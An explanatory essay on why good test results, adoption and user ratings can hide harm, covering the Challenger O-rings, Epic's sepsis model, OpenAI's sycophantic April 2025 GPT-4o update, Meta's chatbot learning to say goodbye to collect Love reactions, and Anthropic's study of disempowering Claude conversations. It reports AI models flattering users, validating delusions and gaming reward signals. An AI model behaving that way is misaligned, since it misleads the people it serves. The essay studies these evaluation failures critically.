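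The engineers' estimate was much closer. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman objected mainly to the way NASA interpreted the damaged seals. Thiokol had designed the joints so that hot gas would never reach the O-rings. On one flight the gas ate a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge that develops a crack a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. Although the bridge still stands, it has no safety factor, because its builders designed it not to crack at all. He also likened the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. The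 damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood, so the next burn could have been three times as deep.

### Getting used to damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In Vaughan's account, each decision looked reasonable to the people at NASA who made it, because they judged it against the last few flights instead of the original design. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives.

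The Commission's report is harsher on the managers but describes the same drift. Engineers first found a burned ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. It had lost 0.053 inches, though the design allowed for no damage. By 1984 NASA was accepting losses of up to 0.090 inches, which it considered the maximum possible, partly because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in the laboratory. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed the way it had checked that joint for leaks, changed the check and kept flying.

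NASA also weakened its own record of the problem. Its tracking system carried forward only damage outside the range seen on earlier flights, so less new damage qualified as that range widened. In December 1985 Thiokol, whose engineers were still looking for a fix, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the system. When the Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem as closed. NASA managers later called the entry an error, but because of it, the problem did not come up as an open issue at the final review. The Commission also found that the people who decided to launch did not know Thiokol had first advised against launching.

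Experiments suggest that this way of judging near misses is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

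That could be sensible if the near miss had taught them that the danger was smaller than they thought. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. People made these decisions on paper, with no lives at stake, so the results cannot show how much the effect contributed to the Challenger launch. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

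### When a near miss is reassuring

A near miss is evidence about two things at once:

chance of disaster = chance of a near miss × chance that a near miss turns into a disaster

The designers had expected no O-ring damage, but 7 of 24 flights had some, so near misses were common. None of the seven ended in disaster, which is some evidence that damaged seals usually held. But with so few damaged flights, even a 35% chance of disaster on each would have left about a 5% chance that all seven returned safely. On balance, the damage should have made NASA more worried.

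Safety specialists distinguish near misses where good prevention stopped the accident from those that ended well by luck. AIHA's *interpreting near misses* calls the first kind "resilient". A near miss is good evidence of resilience if a safeguard built for the purpose stopped the accident and there is separate evidence that it would do so again in worse conditions. Suppose a chatbot writes dangerous instructions and a filter blocks them before the user sees them. The block is reassuring if testers have also planted thousands of such answers and the filter caught every one, but if nobody has tested the filter, the block may have been luck.

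The shuttle's second O-ring was meant as a backup, but tests had shown that the joint flexed at ignition and could leave the second ring unable to seal. NASA formally stopped counting it as a backup in December 1982, yet managers at NASA and Thiokol kept citing it as a reason to fly.

Cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines are a harder case. NASA argued that a crack takes time to grow into a break, so inspecting the blades between flights and replacing cracked ones would keep the engines safe. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. Feynman conceded that NASA might be right, but he wanted to know how well anyone understood how fast cracks grow. With good measurements of that speed, finding a crack in time would be evidence that the inspections worked, but three engines were too few to provide those measurements.

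### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

NASA at least inspected its boosters after each flight. A hospital that buys a prediction tool may never check how often it fails.

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. A high enough score sets off an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it.

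The team looked at 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's own hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays (6,971). Only about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged patients whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics in only 183 of the sepsis cases (7%).

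A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before they switch the model on. This is a fair objection to the counts of alerts and missed cases, which depend on the threshold, but a weak one to the AUC. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms without changing how well the model ranks patients. Later tests elsewhere mostly produced results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a pooled AUC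 of 0.65 across 922,754 patients, with large differences between hospitals.

Even 0.65 may overstate the model's accuracy, because one of its inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. If the score then rises, the rise counts as a correct prediction but comes too late to help. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to treat, and the model did about as well as a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside results range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

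A hospital could easily miss this in its own logs, which would show alerts for patients who did turn out to have sepsis and antibiotics given to those patients. The hospital would have to check which came first to tell whether the alert prompted the treatment or the other way around.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital adapts to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and ran the old version silently alongside it:

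| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and the improvement does not seem to come from relying on doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. When the researchers moved the deadline earlier, to the first of these orders, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

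Staff would still have to check four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the alert would miss 40% of the cases. The test also left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these made up 30% of sepsis cases. Leaving them out is defensible, because no model can give much warning of an illness that a patient arrives with. But catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to only 42% of all the sepsis cases there.

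Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's overall AUC was 0.89, using the same definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but did not fall when the cutoff was the first culture or antibiotic order. It is therefore unclear how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions.

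The choice of patients matters as much as the timing. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Giving low scores to people who are plainly not very ill helps raise a model's AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors have more use for a warning, the AUC was 0.75 even without any cutoff for treatment.

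### Why hospitals adopt a tool

By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after Epic released a better one. This suggests that accuracy doesn't decide which model hospitals use.

Hospitals have other reasons to install a sepsis alert. International guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and US hospitals have to report how well they treat it. Epic, which makes the model, already runs the hospital's records, while a rival's model would need its own connection to them. Switching to the revised version also takes work. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match its inputs to their own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits.

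People who use a bad tool may also not realize it is bad. Nurses notice false alarms, but they have no reason to notice an alert that never came. Doctors find the sepsis some other way, and nobody records the case as a failure of the model. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

How strongly adoption suggests that a tool is good depends on how much more likely people are to adopt a good tool than a bad one. Suppose 60% of hospitals would install an accurate sepsis model and 50% would install an inaccurate one. Then learning that a hospital has installed the model multiplies the odds that it is accurate by only 1.2. If hospitals decided independently, a few dozen installations could be strong evidence. But 731 hospitals in 95 organisations probably made closer to 95 decisions than 731, and organisations that follow the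 same guideline and buy from the same supplier don't judge accuracy independently. Adoption by a few hospitals that had each first measured how many sepsis cases the model missed would be better evidence than adoption by hundreds that had not.

The same question applies to a chatbot with a billion users. People may pick it because it is free, came with their phone or is what their colleagues use. Their choice is decent evidence that it is useful to them, but evidence of safety only to the extent that they could detect harm and would leave because of it.

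### When harmed users leave

People who do leave create a different problem. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. It harms 100 of them, and only 10% of those are satisfied with it. Of the 900 it does not harm, 90% are satisfied. A survey of everyone would find:

(900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 820 / 1,000 = 82%

Suppose the 100 harmed users quit. The next survey reaches the 900 who remain, and 810 of them are satisfied, which is 90%. Satisfaction has risen by eight points, although the chatbot is the same and nobody is better off. This is survivorship bias, because the survey leaves out the users who were harmed. NASA's managers made the reverse error before the Challenger launch by looking only at flights with damage.

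The number of users may not reveal the problem either. If the company recruits 100 newcomers and harms 10 of them, it has 1,000 users again, of whom 892 are satisfied. A chart of the two surveys would show steady use and satisfaction rising from 82% to 89%, while the total number of people harmed would have risen from 100 to 110.

Randomly assigning users to versions in an A/B test does not remove the bias if the company surveys only the users who remain at the end. Say version A harms 100 of its 1,000 users, version B harms 200 of its 1,000, and all the harmed users quit. If 90% of the remaining users of each version are satisfied, and 10% of those who quit are, satisfaction among everyone who started is 82% for A and 74% for B. The company could also detect the difference by counting how many users left each version, but it would not know why they left.

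The remedy is to define the group at the start and follow everyone in it, including those who stop using the product. If some people can't be reached, the company can still calculate how much their answers could change the result. In the original example, 810 of the 900 remaining users are satisfied and 100 people are missing, so overall satisfaction must be between 81%, if none of the missing are satisfied, and 91%, if all of them are. Interviewing a random 20 of the people who left would narrow that range considerably. If two of the 20 were satisfied, the 95% range for the whole group would be about 81% to 84%, which excludes the 90% found by surveying only the remaining users. This assumes that everyone asked gives an answer, but many people don't answer when ratings are optional.

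## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: good test results, bad release

ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are optional too. In April 2025 OpenAI used them to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. The update did well on nearly every pre-release check. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because of its sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

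### From a reward signal to a rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Different signals reward different qualities, such as correctness, safety or appeal to users, and the signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves.

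The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the same week, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

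OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By OpenAI's own account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

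Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, because that was the quickest partial fix. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The two accounts together give this picture of the checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
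|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage for a small number of users | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily |
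| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and undue agreement | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, the company overruled a specific warning.

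OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have had such tests, but also asks what they would have shown. The question is fair, because a company can use a sycophancy score to stop a launch only if it has decided what score is too high.

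OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the subjective impressions of a few testers. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train models, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to look at before release. He thinks researchers find it very hard to let a gut feeling overrule such figures. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the product team by April 2025. Lambert doubts that OpenAI was chasing engagement, because people who train model behaviour at several companies told him they were not thinking about retention at all. Both accounts could be true, since the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide whether to release it.

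The good test results were weaker evidence than they looked. A sycophantic model can be as good at maths and coding as a candid one, so even many high scores on those tests are no evidence against sycophancy. The A/B result was, if anything, weak evidence of sycophancy, because people often like flattery and better ratings were therefore more likely if the model had become sycophantic. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says OpenAI's biggest miss was following its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. Still, a company that held back every version some tester found odd might release very little. OpenAI would have done better to spend a few days measuring what made the testers uneasy, for example by having people grade a few hundred answers for flattery.

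### What an A/B test establishes

A user's behaviour depends on mood, habits, the news and much else besides the version of the chatbot. Random assignment spreads all of this evenly between the two groups, apart from chance. The difference

average outcome with the new version − average outcome with the old version

is therefore an estimate of what the new version caused. That is a stronger conclusion than most telemetry allows. If a company releases a version to everyone and usage rises, the cause could be the start of the school term.

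OpenAI's test result was probably right for the measures, users and time period it covered. The angry posts after the release do not refute it, because people who complain in public are not a random sample. The average user may have liked the new version throughout. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend.

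But an A/B test can miss a harm because none of its outcomes measure it. A user who is told that their idea for a soggy cereal cafe has potential may click thumbs-up, prefer that answer to a more realistic one and come back the next day. This would be a success on all three of OpenAI's measures.

A harm can also take longer to appear than the test lasts. A business can take months to fail, and a person may drift away from friends just as slowly. A two-week test won't reveal a harm that takes two months to appear, however many users it includes. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Longer experiments were feasible, since OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run a month-long study of 981 people in late 2024.

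Even if a company measures the right harm for long enough, the harm may be too rare to show up. Suppose the old version seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, the new version harms twice as many, and the company tests each on 100,000 users. It should expect about 10 cases with the old version and 20 with the new. For rare events, the usual test divides the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum:

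(20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.83

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction only 5% of the time. The result falls short of this, so a report on the test would probably describe it as "no significant difference". The actual counts would vary around 10 and 20, so the test would detect the doubling slightly less than half the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and among that many people such a doubling would harm 50,000 more.

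To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a company needs roughly 23.5/*p* users per version, where *p* is the old version's rate of harm. If it notices only some of the cases, it has to divide that number by the detection probability:

| Rate of harm with the old version | Users per version if the company notices every case | Users per version if it notices 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 470,000 |
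| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | 470 million |

OpenAI could easily have found 235,000 users for each version. For the bottom right cell, each version would have needed almost as many users as ChatGPT had in total.

The significance threshold is also an odd standard for safety, because it guards against reporting a difference that isn't real, when the worse mistake here is to miss one that is. Drug researchers address this with non-inferiority trials, in which a new treatment passes only if the data rule out its being worse by more than an agreed margin. With 10 cases under the old version and 20 under the new, the 95% interval for the new version's effect runs from about 1 fewer case per 100,000 users to 21 more, so the new version would fail with any sensible margin. Even 10 cases under each would not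 rule out an increase of 9 per 100,000, nearly a doubling.

### When the test repeats the training signal

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to judge it, which makes good ratings less informative. Suppose that, among updates not trained on ratings, 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones raise ratings. A rise in ratings then multiplies the odds that an update is good by four. Now suppose that, among updates trained to get high ratings, 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones raise them. The same rise then multiplies the odds by less than 1.1.

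Meta has published an experiment that shows this happening. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. About 1 answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and then trained chatbots with different weights on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test with about a million prompts each:

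| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions had generally correlated with helpfulness, but the correlation broke down under heavy training because the model learned easier ways to get them. Users often leave a Love reaction as they end a conversation, so the most heavily trained version started saying goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. That version would have ranked first if the versions had been judged by Love reactions alone.

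This A/B test also illustrates the problem of rare harms. It was large enough to detect a 9.7% rise in hearts, although that result is less certain than it looks because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when many came from the same users. But if the new training had doubled a harm that occurred in 1 answer in 100,000, the counts would again have been about 10 against 20.

Training relies on a prediction of what users will like. An A/B test can show that this prediction was wrong, but not that users like something bad for them. OpenAI's other two measures, side-by-side preferences and return visits, have the same limitation. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. An independent check would therefore need judges who were not part of the conversation, and the company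 would have to keep their ratings out of training.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI concluded that its evaluations cannot catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The episode partly supports this. Users exposed within three days what the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed, and more testing of the same kind might have missed it too. The embarrassment also sped up unfinished work on sycophancy tests.

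That argument does not justify going from a small test to all users in about a day. A release to 1% of users would have reached some 5 million people and kept the update from the other 495 million. If only 1 in 100,000 of those who received it had complained in public, OpenAI would still have had 50 complaints to read. A company also learns little just by exposing people to a model. People in the A/B test had already received the sycophantic answers, but OpenAI looked at their ratings and visits without measuring how often the model flattered them.

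This flaw was also unusually easy to notice, because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single answer and post a screenshot of it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had kept it in service for about a month and did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Some early signs of trouble had come in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such cases were.

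If a company notices each harm with probability *d*, it will have harmed an average of 1/*d* people by the time it notices one, or 20 people if *d* is 5%. A gradual release gives the company time to react before many more people are harmed, but it doesn't change this average. For flaws that users can't recognise, better detection matters more than a slower release.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

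OpenAI tested its next major release, GPT-5, for sycophancy, which it had not done for the April update. It also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports that the main version scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, where the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But the card does not make clear whether the grader used in training also produced these results. If it did, the improvement may partly reflect training to score well with that grader rather than a real drop in sycophancy.

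Outside tests make it more likely that GPT-5 was a real improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. The pressure that favoured the April update continued after GPT-5's release. Two months later, they report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

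OpenAI ran more checks on later models, but a check can prevent a bad release only if a bad result can stop the launch. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental-health test than the previous version, but released it anyway. For GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, OpenAI described declines on the emotional-reliance test as not statistically significant, which is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a decline that matters. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that OpenAI replaced that model after four weeks with one that its research lead described as better on sycophancy, among other things.

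The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

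A less serious fault shows more directly how OpenAI now finds problems it has no test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its answers asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI resumed the investigation only months later, when the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

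The source was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. Training had also spread the habit to answers given without that personality. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This time the company acted on its testers' impressions and added an instruction to suppress the goblins.

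## User ratings of harmful conversations: studies of Claude and of sycophantic chatbots

The GPT-4o update suggested that thumbs ratings can reward flattery, but flattery does not necessarily harm the user. The largest study of how people rate conversations that could harm them is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at the company.

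### Disempowerment potential

The researchers wanted to know how often Claude disempowers its users. They defined a disempowering conversation as one that makes a user's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from the values they hold, or leads them to act against those values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them wrong ideas about their fitness for other work, or get them to care more about job titles than they normally would. It might also write a cover letter that doesn't reflect their real reasons for applying, which they send unchanged.

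A transcript rarely shows whether a conversation had any of these effects, because it leaves out the user's real values and what they did afterwards. The team therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have them. A visit to the doctor also has this potential, since the doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions, but most patients are better off for going.

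Two models did the labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
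| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates correspond to about 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations in the whole sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

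These rates are rough. More than 95% of the grader's labels were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that labelled every conversation "mild" would pass whenever people had chosen none, mild or moderate. The counts are also so small that even a low rate of false alarms could inflate them.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent Claude's drafts to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, because a person who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it.

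### The ratings

When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation and keeps it longer than an ordinary one. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, on their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own.

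The low ratings are weak evidence that people like bad advice until they act on it, because those ratings follow almost automatically from how the grader found cases where users had acted. It looked for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Someone who sent an angry message Claude wrote, lost a friend and blamed the friend would express no regret and might rate the conversation highly. The high ratings for false beliefs have the same problem, because the signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

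Even so, people with false beliefs are likely to give high ratings, because a rating records what the user thinks of the conversation at the time. A man whom Claude has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him will think that it helped him uncover a plot. Most users in these cases kept their false beliefs, and some had lost money or ended relationships. A more convincing falsehood is likely to get a better rating. A thumbs-down will almost never reveal this kind of harm, so a lack of complaints is no evidence that the harm is rare.

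The experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the idea that people need to see results before they can judge an adviser. Participants completed several trials with either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant. The helpful assistant was more persuasive among participants who received feedback, but its record of being helpful made no detectable difference among those who received none.

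The higher ratings for conversations with only the potential for harm are harder to interpret. People may enjoy being misled, but they may also enjoy getting a clear answer, and some of the decisions they handed to Claude may have turned out well. The average also includes conversations in which Claude failed at a task. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it. But they could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

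### Who clicks

Raters also choose themselves. Suppose a share *s* of users is satisfied, a satisfied user clicks with probability *u*, and a dissatisfied one clicks with probability *d*. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up is then

*su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

If 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate their conversations, 64% of the ratings are thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users then tire of giving feedback and only 2% of them leave ratings, the figure rises to 82%, although users are no more satisfied. Self-selection could also account for some of the Claude result, because people who confide in a chatbot may be more likely to give it a thumbs-up than equally satisfied people who use it to fix a spreadsheet formula.

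The same problem affects the trend over time. In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models are a plausible cause, but the increase built up over several months instead of appearing at the release. Part of the increase came from more conversations about risky subjects, though the rate also rose within those subjects.

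Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more willing to discuss their troubles, whether more vulnerable people had started giving ratings, or whether something else had changed. They suggest, as one possibility, that better models draw fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes. Suppose a company receives 10,000 ratings, of which 6,000 are complaints about plain errors and 200, or 2%, concern conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints about errors, the total falls to 7,000 and the same 200 conversations make up 2.9%. Their share would rise by more than 40% with no change in their number.

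Anthropic also says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which fits poorly with the idea that Claude simply got worse. A random sample of each month's conversations would have been much better evidence than the ratings. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, but it could grade a sample every month and keep only the totals.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

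Randomised experiments ask every participant for a rating, so the ratings don't come only from users who choose to click. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports such experiments.

The researchers began by measuring how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done. They picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's best-known figure, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for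 the Reddit posts was 0% by selection and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of a Reddit post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Compared with the disapproving version, the flattering one had these effects:

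| Experiment | People | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. Some described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise.

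The live chat experiment compared flattery with condemnation. A Tildes forum discussion of the paper, *sycophantic ai decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, quotes the chat instructions, which told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The ratings may also reflect dislike of the critical version rather than a preference for the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

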